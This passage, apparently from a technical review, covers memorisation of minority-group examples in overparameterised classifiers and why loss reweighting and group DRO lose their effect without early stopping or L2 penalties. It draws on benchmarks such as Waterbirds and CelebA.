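# Memorisation of bias-conflicting examples in overparameterised networks and the failure of reweighting

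## Spurious correlations, minority groups and reweighted training

A spurious correlation is a link between an input property and the label that holds in the training data but not in general. If most photographs of cows show grass and most photographs of camels show sand, a neural network can reach high accuracy from the colour of the ground alone, but it will then misclassify a cow on a beach. The usual remedy is to give more weight during training to the rare examples that contradict the correlation. This often has little effect on large networks, probably because they memorise the rare examples, using details peculiar to each. Once the network has fitted these examples, almost no error remains on them for the extra weight to amplify.

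### The Waterbirds dataset

Much of the research relies on one small image dataset, Waterbirds, in which the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built it in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* so that they could control the misleading correlation between bird type and background. They cut birds out of photographs from CUB, a dataset in which every bird's outline is marked, and pasted them onto landscapes from another dataset, Places. Seabirds and waterfowl such as gulls, pelicans and mallards count as waterbirds, and all other species count as landbirds. The water backgrounds are oceans and natural lakes, and the land backgrounds are bamboo and broadleaf forests. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear on water and 95% of the landbirds on land.

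Bird type and background together divide the 4,795 training images into four groups. Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, gives their sizes:

| Group | Background agrees with label? | Training images | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | Yes | 3,498 | 73.0% |
| Landbird on water | No | 184 | 3.8% |
| Waterbird on land | No | 56 | 1.2% |
| Waterbird on water | Yes | 1,057 | 22.0% |

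The bird is the core feature, the part of the input that determines the label. The background is the spurious attribute, a property that correlates with the label in the training data but not in general. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (Fazla and Hashemi, 2026) writes the label as y and the spurious attribute as a, each either +1 or −1. Examples with a = y make up the majority groups, and examples with a = −y make up the minority groups. Majority examples are also called bias-aligned, and minority examples bias-conflicting. The term "bias-conflicting" was in use by the time of *Learning from Failure* (2020), which trains one network to be biased on purpose and uses its difficulties to guide a second. *Mind the Tail* (2026) still applies the term to waterbirds on land.

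A rule that uses only the background gets 4,555 of the 4,795 training images right (95%), but it gets all 240 bias-conflicting images wrong. Average accuracy hides this kind of failure, so researchers report worst-group accuracy, which is the lowest accuracy in any single group. In Kumar's experiment, an ordinarily trained network correctly classified 99.7% of test images of landbirds on land, 93.6% of waterbirds on water, 77.8% of landbirds on water and 57.3% of waterbirds on land, so its worst-group accuracy was 57.3%.

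Average accuracies on Waterbirds depend on how the groups are weighted, because the validation and test sets have a different make-up from the training set. In those two sets, Sagawa and colleagues placed each kind of bird equally often on land and on water, since the rare groups would otherwise have been too small to measure. When they report an average, they weight the groups by their shares of the training data. Kumar reports an overall accuracy of 85.8% for the network just described, but the same four group figures average about 97% when weighted by training shares. The balanced validation set also makes the benchmark easier than most real applications. Sagawa and colleagues acknowledge that choosing training settings by worst-group accuracy would probably be harder and noisier with a skewed validation set.

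### Three other benchmarks

CelebA is a collection of celebrity portraits, with blond hair as the label and gender as the spurious attribute. *SAGE* (2026) lists 71,629 non-blond women, 66,874 non-blond men, 22,880 blond women and 1,387 blond men among the training images. The division into aligned and conflicting examples fits CelebA less neatly than Waterbirds, because being a man strongly predicts not being blond (98% of the men are not), but most women are not blond either, and blond men are the only small group.

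MultiNLI consists of sentence pairs, and the task is to classify whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The spurious attribute is a negation word, such as "never" or "nothing", in the second sentence. About three in four of the training pairs with a negation word are contradictions, based on the group sizes in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026). In the smallest group, which has 1,521 of the 206,175 training pairs, the second sentence contains a negation word but follows from the first. Negation is a less clear-cut example of a spurious attribute than a pasted background, because a negation word affects what a sentence means.

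CivilComments contains about 450,000 comments on online articles, which the model must classify as toxic or not. The spurious attribute is the mention of a demographic identity. *WILDS* (2020), a benchmark collection that includes CivilComments, tracks eight identities, and *Gradient Matching for Domain Generalization* (2021) describes the resulting sixteen combinations of identity and toxicity. These groups overlap because one comment can mention several identities, so weighting by group size does not give each comment a single weight. Some papers merge the eight identities into one attribute, which leaves four groups. The smallest of these is toxic comments that mention no identity, at 4.4% of the training data according to *Using Early Readouts to Mediate Featural Bias in Distillation* (2023).

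These datasets are old by the standards of the field, but researchers still use them. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) tests its method on Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments, so readers can compare recent results with early ones.

### Training objectives

Let θ stand for the adjustable parameters of a network and ℓᵢ(θ) for its loss on training example i. The loss is large when the network assigns the correct label a low probability, and it approaches zero as that probability approaches one. Ordinary training, known as empirical risk minimisation or ERM, looks for the θ that minimises the plain average over all n examples:

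(1/n) Σᵢ ℓᵢ(θ)

Reweighting multiplies each example's loss by a weight before averaging. The standard weight is one over the share p(g) of the training data that belongs to the example's group g:

(1/n) Σᵢ ℓᵢ(θ) / p(gᵢ)

If L(g, θ) is the average loss within group g, the ERM objective is the sum over groups of p(g) · L(g, θ), so each group counts in proportion to its size. Reweighting cancels the shares p(g), leaving the sum of L(g, θ) over groups, so every group counts equally.

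On Waterbirds the weight is about 1.4 (4,795/3,498) for a landbird on land, 4.5 for a waterbird on water, 26 for a landbird on water, and about 86 (4,795/56) for a waterbird on land. One image from the smallest group therefore counts as much as 62.5 images from the largest. Some researchers instead leave the loss unweighted and sample training examples from each group equally often, which is equivalent on average.

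There is good reason to expect reweighting to work. Under ERM, a rule that uses only the background has an error of 5%, and a model that cannot fit every example may well learn it. The reweighted objective counts all four groups equally, and the same rule is right on two and wrong on the other two, so its weighted error is 50%, no better than chance. A rule based on the bird does far better. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) argue in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* that small models trained with reweighting do not rely on the spurious attribute because the training error on the upweighted minority would be too high. Reweighting also has a statistical justification, because the reweighted average estimates the loss on a population in which all groups are equally common. Statisticians have long used such weights when their data differ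 in composition from the population they care about.

Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, drops fixed weights and minimises the loss of whichever group currently has the highest:

max over g of L(g, θ)

The average loss on any mixture of the groups is no higher than the loss on the worst group, so a low worst-group loss protects against any change in the groups' proportions. Sagawa and colleagues (2019) train such a model with an algorithm that keeps one weight per group. At each step the algorithm draws an example, raises the weight of its group by a factor that grows with the loss, rescales the weights to sum to one, and then updates θ in proportion to the group's weight. Groups with high loss therefore gain influence until their loss falls.

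Sagawa and colleagues proved that some set of fixed weights gives the same solution as group DRO when the loss is a convex function of the parameters (bowl-shaped, without separate valleys) and the sets of models and groups are well behaved. Neural networks do not have convex losses, and the same paper gives a non-convex counterexample with two data points. The group DRO solution there has a worst-case loss of 0.6, while minimising a weighted average leads to a worst-case loss of 1.0 whatever the weights. Reweighting and group DRO both require a group label for every training example, but neither requires labels once the model is in use.

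### Overparameterisation and interpolation

A model is overparameterised if it has enough capacity to classify every training example correctly. In experiments that vary model size, overparameterised models are those larger than the size at which training error reaches zero. A model interpolates when it actually fits every training example. An overparameterised network need not interpolate, since a researcher can prevent this by stopping training early or by using a strong enough L2 penalty, a term added to the training loss in proportion to the sum of the squared parameters.

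Without such measures, standard networks fit nearly all their training data. In a 2019 paper, Sagawa and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a common image network, on Waterbirds and CelebA, and the language model BERT on MultiNLI. After ordinary training to convergence, training accuracy was at least 99.9% even in the worst group of each dataset.

Such a figure is weak evidence of what a network has learned. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, note that standard training usually fits mislabelled images and obvious outliers as well, and that networks reach high training accuracy even on large datasets with random labels, where there is no rule to find. A network can therefore classify all 56 training images of waterbirds on land correctly without having learned to recognise waterbirds on land.

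### Two meanings of memorisation

In research on spurious correlations, "memorisation" mostly means that a network fits minority examples in training but fails on unseen members of the same group. Sagawa and colleagues (2020) use the word informally for large models that fit the minority perfectly, but seemingly through patterns that do not generalise. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (You, Dai and colleagues, 2025) defines it as accurate prediction on atypical training examples without the same accuracy in testing. Memorisation in this sense shows up as a much wider gap between training and test accuracy for minority groups than for majority groups. In one Waterbirds network from that paper, the gap was about 12 percentage points in each minority group and less than 1.5 in each majority group. That network had fitted only 48% of the landbirds on water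 and 70% of the waterbirds on land, so the gap can appear well before a network fits every training example.

Feldman and Zhang use a different definition, which applies to single examples. It compares networks trained with an example to networks trained on the same data without it:

mem(i) = Pr[correct on i, trained with i] − Pr[correct on i, trained without i]

The probabilities are taken over the randomness of training, such as the initial parameter values. If networks classify an image correctly in every run that includes it and in 30% of the runs that leave it out, its score is 0.7. Retraining once or more for every example would take far too much computation, so Feldman and Zhang trained thousands of networks on random subsets containing 70% of the data, and for each example compared the runs that included it with those that did not. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization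 Through Composition* (2025) applies a loss-based version of this method to rare examples.

Leave-one-out memorisation does not imply failure on new data. On ImageNet, Feldman and Zhang found memorisation scores of 0.3 or more for about 32% of the training examples. Removing those examples lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for a random set of the same size. They argue that many of these images are the only training examples of a rare type, and that fitting one of them helps with the few similar images in the test set. By contrast, when memorisation is defined by comparing training and test accuracy within a group, poor generalisation is part of the definition.

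On Waterbirds, however, the two definitions pick out the same images. Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, estimated how much each training image affects the network's prediction on that same image, using an approximation that avoids retraining. Under ERM, the scores were higher in the minority groups than in the majority groups. The high scores suggest that the network had not learned a common rule from the waterbirds on land. If it had, leaving one of them out would matter little, because the network could still learn the rule from the other 55.

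### The puzzle of vanishing losses

Suppose a network fits the Waterbirds training set so well that its loss on every image is at most 0.001. Its average loss, which ERM minimises, is then at most 0.001, and so is its highest group loss, which group DRO minimises. The reweighted objective is a sum of four group averages, so it is at most 0.004, even though some of its weights are as large as 86. Since no loss can be negative, this network is close to the best possible value on all three objectives, and no choice of finite weights would change that. Sagawa and colleagues raised this difficulty in 2019, and their group DRO networks needed strong regularisation (a heavy L2 penalty or early stopping) to do well on the worst group. But many different networks fit the same training set. One may have learned to recognise birds, while another may have learned backgrounds together with 240 exceptions.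 Their training losses can be equally small, although on new photographs of waterbirds in a forest the first is mostly right and the second mostly wrong. The weights can help only if they influence which of these networks training reaches, and the final value of the objective does not show whether they do.

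## Training records: when and where networks fit the minority examples

Some researchers have studied how networks come to fit minority examples by recording each group's loss or accuracy after every epoch (one pass through the training data). Others have disabled a few units at a time in trained networks to see which predictions change.

### Bias-aligned examples come first

*Learning from Failure* plots the training loss separately for bias-aligned and bias-conflicting examples. It uses Colored MNIST, where each handwritten digit mostly appears in one colour, and Corrupted CIFAR-10, where each kind of object mostly appears with one kind of corruption. The loss on bias-aligned examples quickly drops to almost zero. The loss on bias-conflicting examples rises at first and begins to fall only when the aligned loss is nearly zero.

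This happens only when the spurious attribute is easier to learn than the core feature. When colour matched the digit in 99% of the training images, a network trained to name the digit scored 50.3% on test images without the correlation, compared with 96.4% after training on unbiased data. When the task was instead to name the colour, with the digit as the potentially misleading cue, accuracy was 99.97% and the two loss curves were almost indistinguishable. *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* (2022) found a similar order in test accuracy on a version of CIFAR-100 in which the label correlates with whether the image is inverted. A ResNet-110 network very quickly became accurate on examples that match the correlation, and its bias declined only gradually afterwards.

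Fazla and Hashemi derived this order mathematically for a simplified network. Let h(x) be the network's output for input x, positive for one label and negative for the other. The margin is then m = y · h(x), which is positive when the network is right. The loss is log(1 + e^(−m)), so a margin of zero gives a loss of log 2, about 0.69, which is what a network pays for rating both labels equally likely. Write βc for the strength of the core feature, βs for the strength of the spurious one and α for the share of bias-aligned examples. At the start of training the average margin changes at these rates:

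bias-aligned: βc/2 + βs(2α − 1)/2

bias-conflicting: βc/2 − βs(2α − 1)/2

The factor 2α − 1 arises because a share α of the examples pushes the network to associate the spurious attribute with its usual label, while the remaining 1 − α pushes it the opposite way. All examples push the same way on the core feature. If βs(2α − 1) > βc, the second rate is negative and the network initially gets worse on bias-conflicting examples. Under this condition, the theorem guarantees a period at the start of training when the loss is below log 2 for every bias-aligned example and above log 2 for every bias-conflicting one. On Waterbirds α is 0.95, so the condition holds if the background is more than about 1.1 times as strong as the bird. If 60% of the examples were aligned, the background would have to be more than five times as strong.

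The proof assumes an infinitely wide network with separate parts for the core and the spurious feature, which share no parameters. It also assumes that each feature is equally strong in every example, though Fazla and Hashemi relax this in a second version. There the loss on a bias-conflicting example k rises at first if

βs(k) · Ss > βc(k) · Sc

where Sc is the sum of the core strengths over the whole training set, and Ss is the sum of the spurious strengths over the aligned examples minus their sum over the conflicting ones. A waterbird with an unmistakable outline against a nondescript patch of trees may therefore escape the initial setback.

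The theorem covers only an initial period of training, whose length it does not specify. It does not address whether the network eventually fits the minority by memorising it or by learning the core feature. The log 2 bounds apply to the loss at the margin averaged over random initial parameters, so a single training run can violate them. Fazla and Hashemi also tested the condition on a linear model with one input per feature, and report that the peak minority loss depended on whether the condition held. The test is loose, however, because the strengths in the theorem correspond to the squares of the input sizes in that model.

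Their evidence from a real network is a set of curves for a ResNet-50 trained on Waterbirds. Every few epochs they recorded the network's average output for training images of landbirds on land, using the full image, the bird alone and the background alone. The output for the background settled much sooner than that for the bird. This supports the assumption that the network learns the background faster, but the curves include no minority images, so they do not show when it fitted those.

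### Error curves for each group

Hu, Tu and Sang (2023), in *Echoes*, tracked each group's training error for 30 epochs on two datasets. In their version of CelebA, the label is whether the person is smiling, with gender and age as spurious attributes. In UrbanCars, the label is the type of car, with the background and an accompanying object as spurious attributes. The two attributes give four groups: in CelebA, for instance, young women are aligned on both attributes, old men conflict on both, and old women and young men conflict on one.

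The error fell in all four groups on both datasets. An ordinarily trained network's error on the bias-conflicting examples of CelebA was close to zero by the end of training. Hu and colleagues also tried generalised cross-entropy, a loss that *Learning from Failure* uses to keep a network biased. It multiplies the usual gradient of each example by p^q, where p is the probability that the network assigns to the correct label and q is a constant between 0 and 1. This gives more weight to examples the network already gets right than to those it gets wrong. The network still overfitted the bias-conflicting examples.

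The first epochs did not separate the groups cleanly either, because the networks still misclassified a noticeable share of the bias-aligned examples. These examples are so numerous that even a low error rate on them makes it hard to find the minority by looking at a network's mistakes. On Waterbirds, a 5% error rate on the aligned images would mean about 228 mistakes, nearly as many as there are bias-conflicting images. Hu and colleagues designed their debiasing method to avoid both difficulties.

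Training error falls whether a network memorises examples or learns the intended feature, such as a smile, so test results are needed to identify memorisation. Nanfack and Belilovsky (2025), in *FairDropout*, plotted training and test accuracy for a ResNet-50 that classified hair colour in CelebA. The gap was large for blond men, the smallest group, on whom test accuracy levelled off at around 45%. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) reports that, on several datasets, networks often reached perfect training accuracy on minority groups but did poorly on them in validation and testing. The problem was worse when the correlation was stronger and two groups were rare instead of one.

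### Timing varies between datasets

The loss curves suggest that networks fit the minority after the majority, yet Ciranni, Pastore and colleagues (2025), citing earlier papers, write in *Diffusing DeBias* that memorisation sets in "within very few epochs". Both can be true, because a network can fit the majority first and still fit the minority within a few epochs. In *Efficient Bias Mitigation Without Privileged Information*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2024) tracked the share of bias-conflicting training examples that a network still got wrong. That share fell quickly on both Waterbirds and CelebA, but at different rates.

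Epochs are a poor unit for comparing how quickly networks fit different datasets. One epoch of CelebA contains 162,770 images, 34 times as many as one epoch of Waterbirds, so at the same batch size it includes 34 times as many parameter updates. Pretraining also affects how quickly networks fit the data. *Understanding Domain Generalization* (2024), which measured how far networks memorise deliberately wrong labels, notes that networks pretrained on ImageNet fit Waterbirds faster than networks that start from scratch.

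The largest contrast comes from *Revisiting the Dataset Bias Problem from a Statistical Perspective* (2024). Its method needs a first network that depends on the spurious attribute, so it matters when that network's training stops. On Colored MNIST with 5% bias-conflicting examples, the network reached about 90% test accuracy within 10 epochs, so the paper stops training after one. On Corrupted CIFAR-10 with 0.5% or 1% bias-conflicting examples, test accuracy had barely improved by epoch 160, so no single stopping epoch would suit both datasets.

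These last figures are for test accuracy, so the Colored MNIST network was learning to recognise digits, not merely memorising exceptions. The share of bias-conflicting training examples seems to matter a great deal. In *Learning from Failure*, ordinarily trained networks correctly classified 75% of bias-conflicting Colored MNIST test images when 5% of the training images were bias-conflicting, but only 28% when 0.5% were.

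Some of the late learning on Waterbirds also carries over to new images. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues trained a ResNet-34 and found that, while the training loss was converging, accuracy on bias-conflicting validation images kept rising. Accuracy on bias-aligned ones dipped for several epochs before recovering, which they interpret as the network unlearning its shortcut. Memorising individual training images is unlikely to produce either change, so late training probably combines memorisation with some learning of the core feature.

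### Disabling single neurons

You et al. tried to find where a network stores memorised examples. They took a ResNet-50 trained on Waterbirds and looked for the neurons (here, channels of the convolutional layers) that mattered most to each group. They ranked the neurons either by gradient, meaning how strongly the group's loss responds to a neuron's weights, or by magnitude, meaning the size of those weights, which gives the same ranking for every group. They then set the top one, two or three neurons to zero and measured training accuracy again.

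With neurons chosen by gradient, the largest change in accuracy was 11.96 percentage points in a minority group, after removing two neurons, and 2.15 points in a majority group, after removing three. Replacing the neurons' weights with small random numbers had much the same effect as zeroing them. Adding a little noise to the existing weights changed accuracy far less, though still more in the minority groups. A search within each layer found influential neurons in several earlier layers as well as the last few.

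On CelebA, zeroing a single neuron changed training accuracy by 10.2 points for the smallest group and by 0.3 to 4.9 points for the other three, a weaker contrast than on Waterbirds.

If these neurons hold memorised examples, zeroing them should change accuracy less on test images, which the network has never seen, than on training images. You et al. made this comparison for neurons chosen by magnitude. The table gives the size of the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for the two minority groups.

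| Neurons zeroed | Landbird on water, training | Landbird on water, test | Waterbird on land, training | Waterbird on land, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.90 | 0.89 | 3.57 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 3.07 | 2.48 | 7.15 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 1.63 | 2.17 | 10.72 | 0.31 |

For waterbirds on land, training accuracy changed by up to 10.7 points and test accuracy hardly changed, as expected. For landbirds on water, training accuracy changed clearly more than test accuracy only with one neuron, and with three neurons test accuracy changed more. These changes involve few images. The 10.7-point change is six of the 56 training images of waterbirds on land, and the 11.96-point change is 22 of the 184 landbirds on water. That larger change comes from the gradient-based selection, which this comparison with test accuracy does not cover.

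A simpler explanation than localised storage is that any disturbance flips a network's least secure predictions first, and minority predictions are generally less secure. When Kumar blurred the training images of a converged network, without targeting any specific neurons, about 70% of its minority predictions flipped, compared with 3.5% to 7.3% of its majority predictions. You et al. also found that the neurons with the largest gradients tend to have unusually large weights, so removing them substantially disturbs the whole network. The comparison with test images weakens this simpler explanation for waterbirds on land, but much less so for landbirds on water.

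### The dissected network was not interpolating

You and colleagues present their results as evidence about memorisation, but the network they analysed, mentioned earlier, was far from fitting its training set. It misclassified 113 of the 240 minority images. The loss on those images cannot have been close to zero, so there was still substantial loss for reweighting to scale up.

Most of the network's test errors on the minority groups come from a failure to fit those groups even in training, as one would expect from a network that still relies mainly on backgrounds. It misclassified 64.3% of the landbirds on water and 43.0% of the waterbirds on land in the test set. Memorisation can account for only the 12-point gap between training and test accuracy in each group.

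The choice of checkpoint may explain part of this. You et al. kept the checkpoint with the best worst-group accuracy on the validation set, which is a form of early stopping. *Understanding Domain Generalization* suggests that this kind of selection is the likely reason it found relatively little memorisation of wrong labels on Waterbirds. Even so, the dissected network is a poor example of ordinary training, because its worst-group test accuracy was 35.7%, while the ordinarily trained baseline in the second half of You et al.'s paper reached 64.0%. The neuron experiments therefore describe a network that had only partly fitted its training set. They do not establish that a network that fits every example relies on a few neurons in the same way.

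### Training against the pruned copy

You and colleagues then based a training method on this finding. If a few neurons do hold the minority examples, a network trained to work without those neurons should do better on new minority images. They first trained a network normally for 40 epochs, then fine-tuned it for 20 more. At the start of each fine-tuning epoch, they copied the network and zeroed the 0.01% of neurons in the copy with the largest gradients or magnitudes. They made two randomly altered versions of each training image, using changes such as cropping and rotation, and passed one through the full network and the other through the pruned copy.

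A contrastive loss then trained the pair to produce similar internal features for the same image and different features for different images. A second loss, the squared error on the labels, kept the network accurate. The gradient-based version calculated gradients from high-loss examples, so this step needs no group labels, although the final checkpoint was chosen by worst-group validation accuracy.

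Worst-group test accuracy rose in all four settings, averaged over ten runs:

| Network and dataset | Ordinary training | Pruning by gradient | Pruning by magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, Waterbirds | 64.0% | 77.3% | 80.9% |
| ResNet-50, CelebA | 47.0% | 57.8% | 55.6% |
| ViT-Small, Waterbirds | 52.7% | 69.6% | 76.5% |
| ViT-Small, CelebA | 47.2% | 56.7% | 52.8% |

These are large gains, though results on Waterbirds varied between runs, with standard deviations of four to six points. It is less clear that the gains come from removing memorisation, because the method changes several things at once. Tests of its individual parts show that the loss and the training schedule also matter a lot. Worst-group accuracy for the ResNet-50 on Waterbirds was 71.3% with the usual cross-entropy loss and 80.9% with squared error, so more than half of the improvement depended on the choice of loss.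 Ten epochs of fine-tuning instead of twenty gave 55.0%, which is worse than no fine-tuning. Starting after 30 epochs of ordinary training instead of 40 gave 65.9%.

Two further results fit poorly with the memorising-neuron explanation. Choosing neurons by their gradients on minority examples alone should target memorisation most directly, but it gave 74.5%, slightly less than the 76.6% obtained with the worst-predicted examples of the full training set. Pruning 10% of the neurons by magnitude, a thousand times the usual share, still gave 73.8%. You and colleagues tested pruning shares from 0.01% to 10% but did not run the method without pruning, so the contrastive fine-tuning alone might account for much of the gain.

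### Memorisation and failure on new examples

Nanfack and Belilovsky acknowledge that finding memorisation and poor test accuracy in the same group is not direct evidence that one causes the other. They therefore looked for the neurons that individual predictions depend on. For each of 100 minority and 100 other training images from CelebA, they removed neurons one at a time until the prediction flipped, choosing neurons whose removal had little effect on a reference batch of other images. Minority images needed considerably fewer removals. Removing the neurons found for a minority image raised worst-group accuracy on the test set in about 75% of cases.

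This experiment goes further than observing a network in training, because it changes the network and measures the effect on unseen images. The results suggest that many of the neurons in question harm performance. But because the experiment changes a network that has already been trained, it cannot show whether the network would have learned a better rule if it had been unable to memorise.

Memorisation also cannot be the whole cause of the failure. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) includes a network trained on a version of Waterbirds with no minority images. This network had no exceptions to memorise, yet its worst-group accuracy was only 38.4%, so the shortcut alone is enough to produce the failure. The same paper found that networks which fail on minority groups have still learned core features that could classify those groups correctly.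 Memorisation might explain why adding minority examples to the training set does so little to correct the failure.

Testing that explanation requires two training runs that differ only in whether memorisation is possible. Photographs do not allow this, so Bayat and colleagues used artificial data. Each input had a core feature and a spurious feature that was easier to learn and agreed with the label in 90% of the training examples. In one run, each input also had a set of random values unique to that example. Both models learned the spurious feature first and eventually fitted the minority training examples, so a record of their training accuracy could not have distinguished them. The model trained without the random values fitted the minority examples by shifting its decision boundary towards the core feature, and it then classified new minority examples correctly. The model trained with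 the random values used them to fit the minority examples, and it failed on new ones.

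## Experiments on example weights, early stopping and weight penalties

Byrd and Lipton (2019), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, directly tested whether example weights affect which solution training reaches by training the same network on the same data with different weights. They found that the weights matter early in training but gradually lose their effect. Other experiments measured how far early stopping and strong L2 penalties help.

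### Class weights fade during long training

Byrd and Lipton trained a convolutional network to tell cats from dogs, using 5,000 photographs of each from CIFAR-10. They scaled down the loss of one class by powers of two from 2 to 256. Including the unweighted case, this gave 17 settings, from 256:1 in favour of cats to 1:256 in favour of dogs. They trained nine networks in each setting for 1,000 epochs, from different random starting points. The task has no designated spurious attribute, so they measured the effect of the weights by the share of test images that a network labelled as dogs.

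Early in training, this share depended strongly on the weights. The effect faded, and after 1,000 epochs the share had no clear relationship to the weights. The same happened with images from the other eight CIFAR-10 classes, such as trucks and frogs, so the networks seem to have learned similar decision boundaries even far from their training data.

The networks also tended to agree on individual images. When the nine networks in each setting voted on a test image, on average 82% of the 17 settings gave the same label. Networks with the same example weights but different random seeds agreed 78% of the time. So changing the example weights seems to have mattered no more than changing the seed, although the comparison is not quite even because voting smooths out some of the random variation.

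The effect of the example weights faded slowly, and the shares began to converge long after the networks had reached perfect training accuracy. Byrd and Lipton also fine-tuned BERT to judge whether two sentences have the same meaning. Researchers usually fine-tune BERT for three or four epochs, but under the more extreme weights the share of pairs labelled as paraphrases took over 100 epochs to settle. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, likewise found that when they retrained only a network's last layer, it approached the end point predicted by theory extremely slowly.

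The weights might have little effect only because every image has one clear label. To test this, Byrd and Lipton flipped 5% of the training labels, so that no sensible rule could fit them all. The network fitted them anyway, and the weights still had little lasting effect.

In another experiment, they used all ten classes and gave one class more or less weight than the others, with the same weights in training and in calculating test accuracy. The weighting improved the weighted test accuracy early on, but the benefit disappeared with further training, after up to 200 epochs in some networks.

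### How weights change the order of learning

*Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (Zhao and Thrampoulidis, 2026) examines the early phase of training, when weights do help. The experiment used four digits from MNIST, two with 100 training images each and two with 10. Without weights, a small convolutional network could tell the two common digits apart by step 40, common digits from rare ones by step 150, and the two rare digits from each other by step 183. With weights, it had learned all these distinctions about equally well by step 70. Test accuracy on the rare digits also rose much earlier with weights than without.

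They explain this with a simplified network that can choose the internal features of each training example freely and minimises squared error. Each distinction between classes has a strength σ, which depends on how many examples bear on it. Technically, σ is a singular value of the matrix of labels. The network learns the distinction after a time proportional to 1/σ, so it learns distinctions among rare classes last. If each common class has R times as many examples as each rare one, the delay between the first distinction and the last, as a multiple of the time needed for the first, is:

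without weights: √R − 1

with weights: √2 · √(R + 1) / (√R + 1) − 1

The weights in this formula are proportional to one over the square root of the class size. For R = 10, as in the experiment, they cut the delay from 2.16 to 0.13, and however large R becomes, the delay with weights stays below 0.41. The simplified network ends at the same outputs with or without the weights, and these match the labels exactly, so the weights affect only how the outputs change during training.

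This analysis suggests why example weights and early stopping might work well together, but it concerns rare classes, and its equations describe only the training data. It does not show that a reweighted network learns core features before spurious ones.

### L2 penalties, dropout and subsampling

An L2 penalty restored part of the weights' effect in Byrd and Lipton's experiments. With a coefficient of 0.001, the share of images labelled as dogs still varied with the weights after 1,000 epochs. To see why a penalty can do this, suppose that group g has weight w(g) and that the penalty is λ‖θ‖², where ‖θ‖² is the sum of the squared parameters. At a minimum of the penalised objective, the gradients satisfy

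Σ w(g) ∇L(g, θ) = −2λθ

with the sum running over groups. Without a penalty, the right-hand side is zero. Once the network fits every group, the gradients on the left are practically zero too, and the equation holds for any weights. With a penalty, some loss has to remain, and the weights help to determine which groups bear it.

Dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training, did not preserve the effect of the example weights, although practitioners often use it for the same purpose as an L2 penalty. Byrd and Lipton attribute the difference to the size of the parameters, which an L2 penalty limits and dropout does not. The effect of batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network, was harder to explain. In a residual network, the example weights still had an effect after 1,000 epochs, but not when they removed batch normalisation.

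With an L2 penalty, the influence of an example's weight depends on the penalty's strength, λ, which has no obvious connection to the imbalance that the weight is meant to correct. Byrd and Lipton ask whether there is a principled way to choose λ or the stopping time, but do not answer the question.

Removing examples had a more lasting effect than changing their weights. When Byrd and Lipton discarded part of one class, the network labelled more test images as the other, now larger class. Scaling down the larger class's loss by the same factor did not undo this. Byrd and Lipton suggest subsampling as a possible alternative to weighting when the training set is large enough.

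### Group DRO with and without regularisation

Sagawa and colleagues compared ERM and group DRO in three kinds of training run. The standard runs used default settings and lasted 300 epochs on Waterbirds, 50 on CelebA and 20 on MultiNLI. To apply a strong L2 penalty, they raised the ResNet-50's λ from the default of 0.0001 to 1.0 on Waterbirds and 0.1 on CelebA. For early stopping, they kept the standard settings but trained the ResNet-50 for one epoch and BERT for three. The table gives training accuracy, then test accuracy, in per cent.

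| Training | Dataset | ERM, average | Group DRO, average | ERM, worst group | Group DRO, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Waterbirds | 100.0 / 97.3 | 100.0 / 97.4 | 100.0 / 60.0 | 100.0 / 76.9 |
| Standard | CelebA | 100.0 / 94.8 | 100.0 / 94.7 | 99.9 / 41.1 | 100.0 / 41.1 |
| Standard | MultiNLI | 99.9 / 82.5 | 99.3 / 82.0 | 99.9 / 65.7 | 99.0 / 66.4 |
| Strong L2 | Waterbirds | 97.6 / 95.7 | 99.1 / 96.6 | 35.7 / 21.3 | 97.5 / 84.6 |
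| Strong L2 | CelebA | 95.7 / 95.8 | 95.0 / 93.5 | 40.4 / 37.8 | 93.4 / 86.7 |
| Early stopping | Waterbirds | 86.2 / 93.8 | 80.1 / 93.2 | 7.1 / 6.7 | 74.2 / 86.0 |
| Early stopping | CelebA | 91.3 / 94.6 | 87.5 / 91.8 | 14.2 / 25.0 | 85.1 / 88.3 |
| Early stopping | MultiNLI | 91.5 / 82.8 | 86.1 / 81.4 | 78.6 / 66.0 | 83.3 / 77.7 |

After standard training, group DRO did no better than ERM on the worst group of CelebA, and only slightly better on MultiNLI. Sagawa and colleagues conclude that the two methods perform similarly in this regime. On Waterbirds, however, group DRO was 17 points ahead, even though both networks fitted every training image. The training objective can therefore affect which interpolating network training reaches. Perhaps 300 epochs were too few for this effect to fade.

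With a strong penalty, neither method could fit all the training examples, and the objective determined which groups had the most errors. ERM's errors were concentrated in the minority. On Waterbirds, its worst-group training accuracy dropped to 35.7%. Its worst-group test accuracy was 21.3%, far below the 60.0% it reached after standard training. Group DRO kept worst-group accuracy at 97.5% in training and reached 84.6% in testing. The penalty also made training accuracy a better guide to test accuracy. On CelebA, the gap between them for group DRO's worst group shrank from 59 points to 7.

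Fitting one group better need not mean fitting the others worse. On Waterbirds with the strong penalty, group DRO also had a higher average training accuracy than ERM (99.1% against 97.6%). A likely reason is that a high loss on 56 images barely raises the average loss in ERM, so reducing it would not offset the penalty on the larger parameters required, whereas group DRO gives that loss full weight.

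These runs do not fully isolate the effect of the penalty, because Sagawa and colleagues also had to lower the learning rate. It was 100 times lower than in the standard runs on Waterbirds and ten times lower on CelebA.

### Early stopping alone can make ERM worse

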